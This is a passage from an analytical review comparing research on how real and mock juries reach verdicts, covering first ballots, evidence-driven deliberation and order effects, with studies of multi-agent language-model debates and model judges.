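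Bornstein and Greene are more hopeful about deliberation, writing, on the basis of other research, that minority jurors apparently accept the majority's position only after careful deliberation has convinced them. The survey doesn't support a claim that strong, unless nearly all of the 269 misread the question or were following a law they disliked. But it does suggest that more jurors were convinced than gave in without being convinced. Applying the 40 and 25 percent rates to each group of jurors gives a rough estimate that more than four-fifths of those who changed their minds during deliberation said afterward that they would have reached the jury's verdict on their own.

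That estimate relies on jurors' memories. They filled in the questionnaire after the trial, when they knew how the jury had decided and how they had voted, and some may have adjusted their recollections to fit the result. Jurors from the same jury sometimes disagreed even about how many people had voted each way, so Waters and Hans had to work out the count from all of their answers.

The data on dissenters do offer some support for MacCoun and Kerr's asymmetry. Of the 167 who would have acquitted while the majority favored conviction, 35 percent held out and hung the jury, compared with 12.5 percent of the 184 who would have convicted while the majority favored acquittal. Waters and Hans found no such asymmetry when they compared first ballots with final verdicts, so in these courts it seems to have had more effect on which dissenters gave in than on which side won.

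### What a first ballot measures

A jury's first ballot can reveal its early verdict only if the jurors vote before they discuss the case, and most don't. Hans and colleagues report that about two in ten jurors in the survey said their jury voted right at the beginning of deliberations, four in ten said it voted early on, and four in ten said the first vote came in the middle or later. Sandys and Dillehay, who interviewed jurors by telephone, also found that juries usually did some deliberating before the first ballot.

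So deliberation may have produced part of the effect that Kalven and Zeisel credited to jurors' initial opinions. Suppose six of twelve jurors favor conviction when they enter the room, an hour's discussion persuades four more, and the jury then takes its first vote, 10 to 2 for conviction. If the jury later convicts, the first ballot will have predicted the verdict, even though discussion produced the majority. The round-0 answers in multi-agent debate are a cleaner measure of initial opinions than most juries' first ballots.

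The laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem because mock jurors can state a preference before anyone speaks. These studies also find that strong majorities usually win, so late voting can't explain the whole pattern. But late voting does make the 90 percent figure from real trials hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of those juries had formed a majority through discussion before their first vote.

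Many jurors in civil cases also say they settle on a verdict during deliberation. In *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000) analyzed questionnaires from 1,385 jurors in 172 Arizona trials. Waters and Hans report that 46 percent of these jurors said they made up their minds during deliberation, far more than named any other stage. Jurors tended to decide later in complex cases and in weak cases. More educated jurors began to lean toward one side earlier than others, but they changed their minds more often and reached a decision later.

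The Arizona data came from the evaluation of a reform that let jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, so some jurors may have exchanged views before formal deliberation started. No matching figure exists for the felony trials. The advisory committee for that survey strongly recommended leaving out a question about when jurors made up their minds, because it worried that the question could give lawyers grounds to challenge verdicts.

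Researchers have also filmed real jury deliberations in 50 Arizona civil trials, most of them about car accidents. According to the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, the researcher Shari Diamond said it is a misconception that jurors make up their minds before deliberating, that they vote at once, and that the majority browbeats the rest. She said the actual deliberations were "far more complicated". Unlike the surveys, this work doesn't depend on what jurors remember. But to get permission to film, the researchers agreed that nobody else would ever see the tapes, so other researchers can't check their interpretation.

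Even when a jury votes immediately, its first and last votes may match because the evidence shapes both. In the felony survey, stronger evidence against the defendant made jurors more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot, whether the jurors or the judge rated its strength. Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004), in *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, call the strength of the evidence the "primary determinant" of criminal verdicts, ahead of jurors' attitudes and backgrounds.

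Judges are a useful comparison because they hear the trial but take no part in the deliberation. In the trials Kalven and Zeisel studied, judge and jury agreed on the verdict 78 percent of the time. The jury's first ballot can't have influenced the judge's opinion, so this agreement must come mainly from what both saw in court. First ballots predict verdicts better than judges do, so the jurors' own leanings and the discussion explain some of the outcome, but much less than one might infer from the 90 percent figure.

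The remainder probably matters most in close cases. Kalven and Zeisel hypothesized that jurors are freer to follow other influences when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one side. Devine and colleagues found support for this in later studies. Pretrial publicity, for example, had little or no effect on verdicts when the evidence was very weak or very strong, and its largest effect when the evidence was in between. Both discussion and jurors' prejudices have more room to change the verdict in these cases.

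### Arguments, numbers and momentum

In 1984, Stasser and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the number of jurors on each side from the effect of their arguments. They set up mock juries with a two-thirds majority for one verdict. In some of these juries, two members of the majority argued for the opposite verdict, which added arguments for the minority's side without changing the initial split in preferences. Devine and colleagues report that jurors' changes of preference followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the initial split.

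This suggests a different reason why first ballots predict verdicts. A larger faction usually has more speakers and so produces more arguments, which would tend to make it win even if no juror cared how many others were on each side. Devine and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that majorities win by exchanging information rather than by pressure to conform.

That reading seems a little too strong. When two more people argue for acquittal, the other jurors may infer that it has two more supporters, so the experiment may have changed the apparent head count as well as the arguments. The result also concerns the number of arguments jurors heard, not their quality. A juror who would be moved as much by five bad arguments as by five good ones isn't updating on reasons in any useful sense. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the view that initial private preferences fix the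 outcome, because those preferences stayed the same while the discussion changed, and the jurors moved with the discussion.

Several other studies found that what jurors say helps to predict the result even when the opening split is known. Tanford and Penrod (1986) had mock juries decide three charges and found that discussion added most to the prediction for the first. Devine and colleagues suggest that arguments may influence early votes, while pressure from the majority mainly determines later ones. If so, a single jury can both update on arguments and conform to its majority.

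Kerr (1981) tracked mock jurors' preferences continuously during deliberation. Movement tended to start slowly and speed up as the jury approached agreement, and it rarely changed direction. The first shift predicted the verdict better than the opening split did. Kerr reported no analysis that combined the two predictors, so some of the first shift's predictive power may come from the opening split. If its advantage is real, the verdict depends partly on who moves first during deliberation, and not only on the opening votes.

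This momentum could come from arguments that pile up on one side, or from jurors who join a side because it is gaining. An earlier experiment by James Davis and colleagues (1976) partly supports the second explanation. Juries that voted publicly moved slowly at first and then faster, much as Kerr found, while juries that voted privately moved quickly at first and then slowed down. Jurors apparently behave differently when they can watch others change sides, which would be surprising if only the arguments mattered.

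Kameda and Sugimori (1995) found that mock juries with the same opening split reached different outcomes depending on who talked to whom. Each six-person jury started with a 4 to 2 split in a capital case. Half of the juries deliberated together throughout and usually chose the death penalty. The other half first met in two groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. When these juries came back together, they never chose death and generally hung. The minority may have succeeded because the two had time to develop better arguments, or simply because each had found an ally.

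Allies also matter in real trials. Kalven and Zeisel thought that one or two jurors could hold out to the end only if they had allies at the start. In the felony survey, half of the hung juries had three or more dissenters, while dissenters on juries that reached a verdict were most often alone. Social pressure would produce this pattern, since a lone juror is easier to wear down. So would close evidence, which leaves more jurors unconvinced and gives them more to say.

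Dissenting jurors also tended to report earlier first votes. Waters and Hans used a scale from 1, for a first vote at the beginning of deliberations, to 6, for a vote only at the end. Jurors who agreed with the outcome averaged 3.1, those who went along against their own preference 2.8, and holdouts 2.5. Fifty-three percent of holdouts and 47 percent of those who went along reported secret ballots, compared with 37 percent of jurors in the majority. Both differences remained when Waters and Hans controlled for jurors' views of the evidence and the law. Juries may choose to vote early and in secret because they are already divided, but Waters and Hans think the timing and secrecy of a vote may also have their own effects, by making jurors more or less willing to speak up.

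## Verdict-driven and evidence-driven deliberation

Juries that vote early tend to discuss a case differently from juries that vote later. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described the two styles in *Inside the Jury* (1983). Verdict-driven juries vote at the outset and organize their discussion around the verdict options, while evidence-driven juries review the evidence before voting. Standard multi-agent debate resembles the verdict-driven style because every agent answers before reading anything from the others. If early voting makes juries worse at weighing evidence, answering first may do the same to agents.

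### How the two styles work

Hastie, Penrod and Pennington formed 69 mock juries of twelve from people called for jury service in Massachusetts. Each jury watched the same three-hour film of a reenacted murder trial, then deliberated on camera. The defendant, Frank Johnson, had stabbed Alan Caldwell outside a bar. Caldwell had threatened Johnson with a straight razor that afternoon, and Johnson testified that Caldwell drew it again in the fight. But the medical examiner had found the razor closed in Caldwell's back pocket. Each jury could return a verdict of first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or not guilty.

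Moss (1984) explains in *Book Review*, an assessment of the study for lawyers, that verdict-driven juries began with a ballot. Each faction then searched the testimony for facts that supported its verdict. A juror who had voted for murder might cite the closed razor against the claim of self-defense.

Evidence-driven juries held their public votes late. Their members considered how the facts bore on several verdicts instead of arguing for one, and they tried early on to agree on the most likely story of what had happened. Such a jury would discuss the razor as part of the story, asking whether Caldwell ever took it out. These juries asked which verdict fit the story only after they had settled it.

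Devine and colleagues report that 28 percent of the juries (about 19) were verdict-driven, 35 percent (about 24) were evidence-driven and 38 percent (about 26) mixed the two styles.

Hastie and colleagues preferred the evidence-driven style. In passages that Moss quotes, they call verdict-driven juries "relatively hurried" and "cursory on testimony-law connections", meaning that they did little to link testimony to the legal definitions. These juries discussed the case less vigorously than evidence-driven juries and evaluated the evidence in a more fragmentary way. Their members also considered themselves and one another less persuasive and less open-minded. Hastie and colleagues recommended that judges tell juries to start by reviewing the evidence and "to avoid early or frequent vote-taking".

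### Does postponing the vote improve deliberation?

The juries chose their own styles, so something other than style may explain why the evidence-driven ones were more thorough. Case difficulty can't explain it, because every jury saw the same trial, though in real courts easy cases may well invite early votes and need less discussion. Juries also sometimes vote early when they disagree. In the survey of real felony trials, dissenting jurors tended to report earlier first votes.

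The voting rule is a more serious rival explanation. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) describes how a third of the juries had to be unanimous, a third needed ten votes and a third needed eight. Juries that didn't need unanimity voted sooner and were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven. Deliberation averaged 138 minutes under unanimity, 103 with ten votes required and 75 with eight. Some of the hurry that Hastie and colleagues saw in verdict-driven juries may therefore come from a rule that let them stop early. Saltzburg adds that nearly all the mock jurors seem to have served before and would have known that unanimity was the norm. When the researchers told them that eight or ten votes were enough, they may have concluded that they were supposed to stop at that number.

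The verdicts don't show which style is better either. The study's legal experts considered second-degree murder the correct verdict. Thirty-nine of the 69 juries chose it, although only about a quarter of jurors had favored it before deliberating, so the discussions must have changed many jurors' minds. Six juries chose first-degree murder, which the experts thought untenable, and none of the six had to be unanimous. Saltzburg objects that a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four verdicts, and that the experts may have been influenced by the real trial, which ended in a conviction for second-degree murder. This objection seems right, and without an agreed correct verdict the study can't show which juries decided the case better, only which discussed it more fully.

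*Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) used a slightly shortened version of the same film with 18 mock juries in California. Nine juries voted within their first 36 coded remarks. The other nine held no vote before remark 254, and four of them never voted in the hour they had. The juries that postponed voting talked more, brought out more facts and spent more time on the important issues. All 18 had the same instructions, so the voting rule can't explain these differences.

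Ellsworth notes that the judge told the jurors to stay open-minded, and that a few took this to mean they should not begin with a vote. Jurors that careful might have discussed the case thoroughly even if they had voted first.

Ellsworth also describes evidence-driven discussion less favorably than Hastie and colleagues do. Without an opening vote, the talk resembled "a random walk through the facts and issues". With one, it was slightly more organized, because jurors in the middle often began by asking those with extreme positions to explain themselves. Under both styles, jurors kept returning to the facts that mattered. Most juries brought up the closed razor early, then moved on. Later someone would suggest that Caldwell had put it in his pocket by reflex after the stabbing, or that a policeman or passer-by had put it there. The jury would eventually reject these ideas as far-fetched and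 agree that Caldwell had never drawn it.

Postponing the vote did not affect how much time juries spent on the law, which they handled badly. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it corrected an error 52 percent of the time and introduced one the other 48 percent. Ellsworth concludes that juries do not recognize the right legal answer when they hear it. An evidence-first agenda gives jurors more material to consider, but it seems unlikely to help with questions on which they can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

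### The same opinions can produce different verdicts

Experimenters have to assign juries a procedure to separate its effect from that of the kind of jury that chooses it. In 1991, Tatsuya Kameda assigned procedures to mock juries in a civil case. In some juries, jurors formed their own overall verdicts before the group discussion, while other juries took up two legal criteria as a group, one after the other.

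Suppose that a defendant is liable only if they were careless and their carelessness caused the injury. Six jurors hold these opinions:

| Jurors | Was the defendant careless? | Did it cause the injury? | Juror's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | liable |
| 2 | yes | no | not liable |
| 2 | no | yes | not liable |

If the jurors vote on the verdict, the defendant wins 4 to 2. If the same jurors, with the same opinions, vote on each criterion in turn, they decide 4 to 2 that the defendant was careless and 4 to 2 that the carelessness caused the injury, so the defendant is liable.

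The effect reverses when either of two grounds is enough for liability. Suppose two jurors accept only the first ground, two accept only the second, and two accept neither. Four of the six then think the defendant is liable, but each ground loses 4 to 2 if the jury votes on it separately.

Kameda's juries showed this pattern. Devine and colleagues report that the "elemental" procedure led to more findings of liability when the law required both criteria and fewer when either was enough, while the "compound" procedure had the opposite effect. By the arithmetic above, the elemental juries should be the ones that settled each criterion in turn. Devine and colleagues describe them as the ones whose members judged individually first, so they probably swapped the two descriptions. Either way, the experiment is better evidence of causation than the studies of self-chosen styles, because Kameda assigned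 the procedures.

A difference in verdicts between the two procedures does not show that one makes people reason better. A jury or a group of models can reach a different verdict without any member changing its view, because the procedure combines the same opinions differently. Anyone who reorganizes a multi-agent debate around the evidence and gets a different final answer would need to check whether the individual agents changed their views.

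### Announcing preferences before sharing facts

Unlike the murder trial, the hidden profile task, which psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, has a right answer. Each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack. The facts that everyone has favor a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining the facts its members hold separately.

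*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people must choose between three places in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each person also knows a different fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only North Hill.

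Groups often fail at such tasks because members never mention the facts that only they know. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on AI facilitators for human groups, attributes this partly to limited effort and time. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests a social reason: people rate each other as more capable when they mention things the others already know. High-status members and experts, who have less need to impress, share more of what only they know.

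Sharing preferences at the start makes group decisions worse, according to *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010). In three of the paper's four experiments, participants worked alone on a simulated group decision. Jarrett (2010) describes the procedure in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. Each participant read some information about several job candidates. Some then saw made-up preferences attributed to the other group members, while the rest saw none. Everyone then received all the other members' information. Participants who had seen the preferences were less likely to choose the best candidate.

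Because every participant received all the facts, a failure to share them can't explain the difference. The participants who knew the preferences paid less attention to the information, and a memory test supported this. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also tested whether people were bolstering their own positions or had more to read, and ruled out both explanations. In the fourth experiment, 180 students in 60 groups of three discussed the candidates face to face. Again, groups that began by exchanging preferences did worse, for the same reason.

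These experiments are the best evidence that early verdicts can harm deliberation, because the experimenters controlled who saw the preferences and each task had a right answer. However, a hidden profile is designed so that people's first preferences are usually wrong, so announcing them spreads misleading information. In ordinary cases, where first impressions are more often right, announcing them might do less harm or even help. But knowing the others' preferences hurt even when one of the other members favored the correct candidate, which counts against misleading preferences as the explanation. The damage may come largely from people listening less once they know where everyone stands, which could happen in ordinary cases too.

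Postponing the announcement of verdict preferences also leaves each member's private preference in place. A juror who has silently decided on murder can sit through an evidence-driven discussion without being open to another verdict.

### Twelve models in a jury room

The closest AI counterpart to a mock jury is a simulation of the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man accused of stabbing his father. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve copies of a model the personalities of the film's jurors and a case file with eight items of evidence. Another model chose who spoke next. Each juror had to state a vote every twelve turns. A run ended when the jurors were unanimous, or in a hung jury if no votes changed for three consecutive polls.

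Ersoz tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Scout, under three conditions. In the baseline, each juror's description included the opening vote from the film, so the jury started at 11 to 1 for conviction. Another condition added an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and not cling to a first instinct. The last removed the assigned vote and let each juror form a position from the evidence. With three runs for each combination, there were 18 in all. The average number of vote changes per run was:

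| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned opening vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Seventeen of the 18 juries hung. The other, in one of Llama's three runs without an assigned vote, acquitted unanimously after 64 turns and six vote changes. Ersoz concludes that the models mostly anchor on their starting positions, and that removing the assigned vote lets a flexible model reason from the evidence.

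The acquittal is weak support for that conclusion. If exactly one of the 18 runs was going to reach a verdict by luck, whatever the condition, there was a one in three chance that it would have been among the six runs without an assigned vote. This jury is also unlikely to have reproduced the film's plot, in which a lone dissenter persuades eleven others. Every juror who initially favored conviction had to change their vote at least once to reach a unanimous acquittal. There were only six changes in total, so at least half the jury already favored acquittal at the first poll.

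This condition was not an evidence-driven jury either, because the jurors still had to vote every twelve turns, and the first poll came after each had spoken about once. The published character descriptions also contain more than the opening vote. One juror is "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", another is the strongest intellectual advocate for conviction, and the dissenter is "unshakeable". If those lines stayed in when the vote was removed, the descriptions still contained part of the early verdict.

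In the other two conditions, the design made a hung jury likely. The vote starts at 11 to 1, so an acquittal needs at least eleven changes of vote, and a conviction needs the one juror whose description tells the model not to give way. The shortest runs stopped after 36 turns, or three per juror on average. Ersoz regards these endings as genuine impasses. But a model that keeps to its assigned character is following instructions, which is weak evidence of how it treats a verdict it has reached by itself.

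Llama's larger number of changes is also hard to interpret. Ersoz calls it flexibility and suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it had more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people rate highly. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Ersoz acknowledges that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4o's training. The experiment had no reflection control, so some of the changes may be instability. That would fit Ersoz's observation that the amount of evidence jurors cited did not predict changes of vote. Ersoz attributes the changes to the random element in how models choose words.

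Models have probably read the script of *12 Angry Men*, or at least many summaries of it, so they may be acting out remembered characters instead of weighing the case. The Llama jurors sometimes declared the jury unanimous when it wasn't, wrote stage directions for leaving the room and added "THE END." Ellsworth had a similar problem with human jurors. An amateur actor who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men* dominated one mock jury's discussion with arguments from the play, so Ellsworth dropped that jury from the analysis.

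This small study used one case and two models that were no longer among the leading ones in 2026, so it can't settle whether models deliberate. Testing whether an assigned verdict makes a model harder to persuade would require many more runs, unfamiliar cases and jurors without scripted opinions.

### Pooling evidence before voting

Hidden profiles test models more directly, because the right answer is known and researchers can see whether the necessary facts came up. Li and colleagues first ran three such tasks with groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The accuracy figures were:

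| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion therefore changed conclusions in both people and models, but both still did much worse than they could with all the facts in front of them. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of agents from 15 models averaged 30.1 percent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. The scores before discussion are low partly because Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents rarely solved it with their own share of the facts. The scores after discussion are more informative, since that selection didn't prevent the agents from telling one another what they knew.

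The agents could use a private fact once another agent mentioned it, but they rarely looked for one and settled early on the option that the shared facts favored. Nobody had told them that the others might know different things. Longer discussions did not remove the problem and larger groups made it worse, but a simple structured communication protocol raised accuracy substantially.

This failure differs from Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's result, in which people had all the facts and neglected them. It also applies less directly to ordinary multi-agent debate, where every agent sees the whole question. Agents working on the gem problem, for example, have the same facts and differ only in their calculations.

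*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an evidence-driven procedure for models. After each message, every agent privately reports how probable it considers each answer. A controller, which can be a set of fixed rules or a model, uses these reports to choose the next step. It can request a fact nobody has mentioned, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, have an agent challenge the leading answer, or call on an agent that has said little.

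The controller also watches for agreement that comes too soon. Let $p_t^*$ be the average probability that the agents give to the leading answer after message $t$, and let $G_t$, between 0 and 1, measure how much useful new evidence that message contained. With $K$ possible answers, the score for premature consensus is

$$P_t = p_t^*(1 - G_t)$$

if $p_t^*$ is above 0.70, $G_t$ is below 0.30 and $t$ is less than $K + 2$. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose there are three possible answers and, after the second message, the agents on average give one of them 80 percent. If that message scored only 0.1 for new evidence, $P_t$ is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The rule-based controller allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if the leading answer has strong support, disagreement is low and the premature-consensus score is zero. This is close to the advice that Hastie and colleagues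 wanted judges to give juries.

Across 12 models, the method was more accurate than fixed and unstructured discussions, and sometimes more accurate than agents that had all the evidence from the start. The delayed vote can't explain all of this improvement. When an agent is asked for a fact that nobody has shared, it also learns that such facts exist, a possibility the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments failed to consider. And although the agents don't see one another's probabilities, the next speaker learns which answer is ahead when asked to challenge it. To isolate the effect of early verdicts, an experiment would have to hide the agents' first answers from one another and leave the rest of the discussion unchanged.

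## Order effects in juries and AI debates

Changing the order of a discussion is another way to test whether an early verdict controls the outcome. An order effect is a difference in outcome caused only by the sequence in which people vote, speak or present evidence. If the same evidence leads to a conviction in one sequence and an acquittal in another, the evidence alone did not settle the verdict.

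Bayes' rule shows why the order of evidence shouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a juror starts at even odds of guilt and hears two independent pieces of testimony. One is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if they are innocent, and the other is twice as likely if they are innocent. The odds of guilt become $1 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$, a probability of about 67 percent, whichever testimony comes first.

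Experimenters can vary the order of evidence, speakers, and votes. Evidence order is the easiest to isolate, because a judge can read the same two arguments with either one first. Speaking order is harder to isolate because later speakers respond to earlier ones, so changing the order also changes what people say. When people vote in turn, later voters learn where earlier ones stand, even though they hear no new arguments.

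An order effect can come from fixation on the first argument, which psychologists call primacy, or from too much movement toward the last, which they call recency. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the strength of two arguments on a scale where ideal reasoners simply add them up, with positive numbers favoring guilt. A judge gives weight $w_1$ to whichever argument comes first and $w_2$ to whichever comes second. The judge's conclusion when A comes first then differs from the conclusion when B comes first by

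$$(w_1 - w_2)(e_A - e_B).$$

An ideal judge gives both arguments a weight of 1, so the difference between the weights is zero. A difference of 0.5 can mean that the judge underweights the second argument (weights of 1 and 0.5) or overreacts to the first (weights of 1.5 and 1). A judge who ignores both arguments also shows no order effect, so the absence of one doesn't prove that a judge is open to persuasion.

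### The order of votes and charges

In 1988, James Davis and colleagues set up evenly split mock juries and controlled the voting procedure. Devine and colleagues report that juries acquitted 75 percent of the time when the "not guilty" faction voted first and 61 percent when the "guilty" faction did. When everyone voted at once, the figure was 69 percent.

Jurors were under the most pressure when they voted right after three opponents. When the poll came before any discussion, jurors who favored acquittal and voted fourth, after three guilty votes, were five times as likely to change sides as jurors who voted simultaneously. This did not happen when the poll came after five minutes of discussion. Jurors who favored conviction and voted after three "not guilty" votes also changed sides unusually often in both the early and late polls, especially the late ones. Nobody had argued for either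 side before the early polls, so jurors who switched in them were responding to the votes.

A follow-up in 1989 used juries split 4 to 2. When the two members of the minority voted first, the next juror was much more likely to switch than in a simultaneous vote, even though that juror's side had four of the six votes. Davis and colleagues used the term "local majority" for a faction that seems to be ahead only because of who has voted so far. In 1993, they found that the damages jurors recommended in civil cases depended on whether the amounts named before theirs were rising or falling.

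These experiments provide good evidence that voting order affects how individual jurors vote. The evidence that it changes verdicts is weaker, and Devine and colleagues consider it unclear how much polling affects them. The 14-point gap in acquittals comes from one experiment with evenly split juries, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome. A local majority may have a larger effect when it lasts, as it did in Kameda and Sugimori's capital juries, where jurors in the overall minority first met in a subgroup they dominated. But those jurors also had time to argue, unlike voters in a quick poll.

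The order of charges matters too. In 1984, Davis and colleagues asked mock juries to decide on reckless homicide, aggravated battery and criminal damage to property. Some juries started with the most serious charge and others with the least serious, so both groups considered battery second. Juries that had considered homicide first were more likely to convict on the battery charge. Juries were also more likely to convict on a later charge if they had convicted on an earlier one.

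One explanation is fixation, since a jury that has declared someone guilty of homicide may find it awkward to acquit them of battery. But the charges overlapped, and jurors who had just agreed on the facts of a death might reasonably apply that conclusion to the battery charge. Jurors who acquitted on the gravest charge may also have wanted a compromise, though that would tend to raise battery convictions among juries that had not convicted on an earlier charge. Whatever the reason, the juries had heard about all three offences before deliberating, so an ideal jury would have reached the same battery verdict in either order.

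### Discussing a case before the trial ends

Courts have traditionally told jurors not to discuss a case until deliberation, partly because the side that brings the case presents its evidence first, and jurors who talk early might make up their minds before hearing the defense. Arizona began to allow earlier discussion in civil trials in the 1990s, provided that all the jurors were present and kept an open mind about the outcome.

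Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues filmed 50 Arizona civil trials and could check whether jurors kept to this rule. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* reports that jurors made early statements about the verdict in 22 of the 35 juries that were allowed to talk and had breaks in which to do it. They made 201 such statements, 79 percent of them after the first defense witness had testified. Of the statements about liability, 89 favored the defendant and 34 favored the plaintiff, the opposite of what critics of the reform had feared.

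In 11 of the 20 cases where jurors made early statements about liability, at least one juror had abandoned their stated position by the last vote. The court had randomly assigned most of the trials to allow or forbid discussion, and plaintiffs won 64 percent of the 28 cases with discussion and 67 percent of the 12 without. Because the second group had only 12 cases, each verdict shifts that group's win rate by about eight points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

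Judges also recorded how they would have decided. They agreed with the jury in all 11 cases without early statements, in 10 of 11 with a few, and in 6 of 10 with nine or more. Two of the four disagreements in this last group suggest how an early opinion might do harm. In both, the jurors had assumed that a driver who was partly to blame for an accident could recover nothing. They learned only at the end that they could divide the fault, and they still found for the defendant. Diamond and colleagues can't say whether the earlier talk made these jurors less receptive to the instruction, but they suggest explaining the rule at the start of the trial.

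Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes a later mock-jury experiment in which Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018) let some juries talk between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's. They also varied whether each side's strong evidence came early or late. Discussion changed the rate of verdicts for the plaintiff by 26.5 points overall. The juries that talked gave more weight to the evidence they heard afterward, perhaps because they treated the earlier evidence as already covered.

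This was a recency effect, but such an effect can hurt the side that speaks last. If the defense case is very weak, paying more attention to it helps the plaintiff. This may explain why the Arizona trials showed no overall tilt. Discussion could have helped plaintiffs in some cases and defendants in others, and comparing average win rates would then hide the effect. However, Kerr and Jung tested only one short discussion at the midpoint of balanced cases, while the Arizona jurors could talk at every break.

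Neither study supports the fear that early discussion commits jurors to the first side's story. The studies differ on whether early discussion is harmless, and Kerr and Jung's result deserves more weight on that question because they controlled when the strong evidence appeared.

### Who speaks first in an AI debate

In standard multi-agent debate, all agents answer at once, but in some versions they take turns, and each reads everything said so far. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested whether the order of turns affects the result. Each four-round debate had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which spoke either before both copies or after them. The majority answer became the final answer. The experiment covered ten pairings of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions.

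Xu and colleagues also asked each model every question alone to get an early verdict from outside the debate. On questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed and the debate adopted one of their answers, the group chose the strong model's answer 79.8 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8 percent with the strong model first and 66.4 percent with it last, both higher than the strong model's 62.3 percent alone.

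The gap in accuracy is surprisingly small. About 45 percent of questions counted toward the measure of influence, so a 21-point shift means the final answer moved to the strong model's side on roughly nine questions in every hundred. Only about two more questions in every hundred were answered correctly. In many of those nine cases, then, either both models must have been wrong or the weak model must have been right.

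Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first. A strong model that speaks last has just read the answers of two weak agents, which often agree because they are copies of one model. Its position is much like that of Davis's jurors who voted after a run of opponents. When the strong model speaks first, the weak agents read a better argument before they commit to an answer, and some may switch because they follow its reasoning. An experiment that also put the strong model between the two weak ones would help separate these explanations.

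Another of their results suggests that deference matters. When they told the strong model, still speaking last, to be disagreeable, its answer won 9.6 points more often and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Telling it to be agreeable reduced its influence by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy by 5.1 points. These instructions hardly changed how well models did alone, so they probably affected how readily the strong model deferred. Speaking order also had less effect on influence when the strong model was much better than the weak one.

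Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that found the opposite bias. Qian Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearranged finished statements within the prompt an agent reads before updating, and the later statements had more influence. The two results are compatible, because an agent may pay most attention to the last thing it reads while the first speaker still gains from shaping everything the others write afterward.

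First-speaker effects don't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents played a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. They gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then gave closing remarks. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7. Across all six speaking orders, the first speaker pulled attitudes in the opening statements and early rounds toward its own position. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same regardless of who had spoken first.

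The early advantage may have faded because the agents drifted back to opinions built into the underlying model, rather than because ten rounds of argument corrected it. Bandaru and colleagues found that neutral agents usually sided with the Democrat and that Republican agents moved toward the others, then moved further when the prompt announced that it was time for concluding remarks. If the early verdict came from training and not from the first speaker, the debate would end the same way in every speaking order. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

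### Reversing the parties before a model judge

Judged debate allows a stricter test, because experimenters can keep the wording of the arguments the same and change only their order. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judges, including some models tested at two levels of reasoning, then read one argument for each party and decided who should win.

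A good judge, they write, should be open to persuasion but should not simply agree with the better advocate or the latest argument. Since these cases have no agreed answer, they measured persuadability by comparing advocates. If one advocate wins $m_1$ of $n$ trials and its rival wins $m_2$, the judge's persuadability is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

Each advocate argued for a randomly assigned side, so a judge who ignored the arguments would split the wins about evenly and score close to 0, while one who always favored the same advocate would score 0.5. All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to just over 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Legal substance explains part of the gap between advocates, since an advocate did slightly better when it had seen the arguments from the real case.

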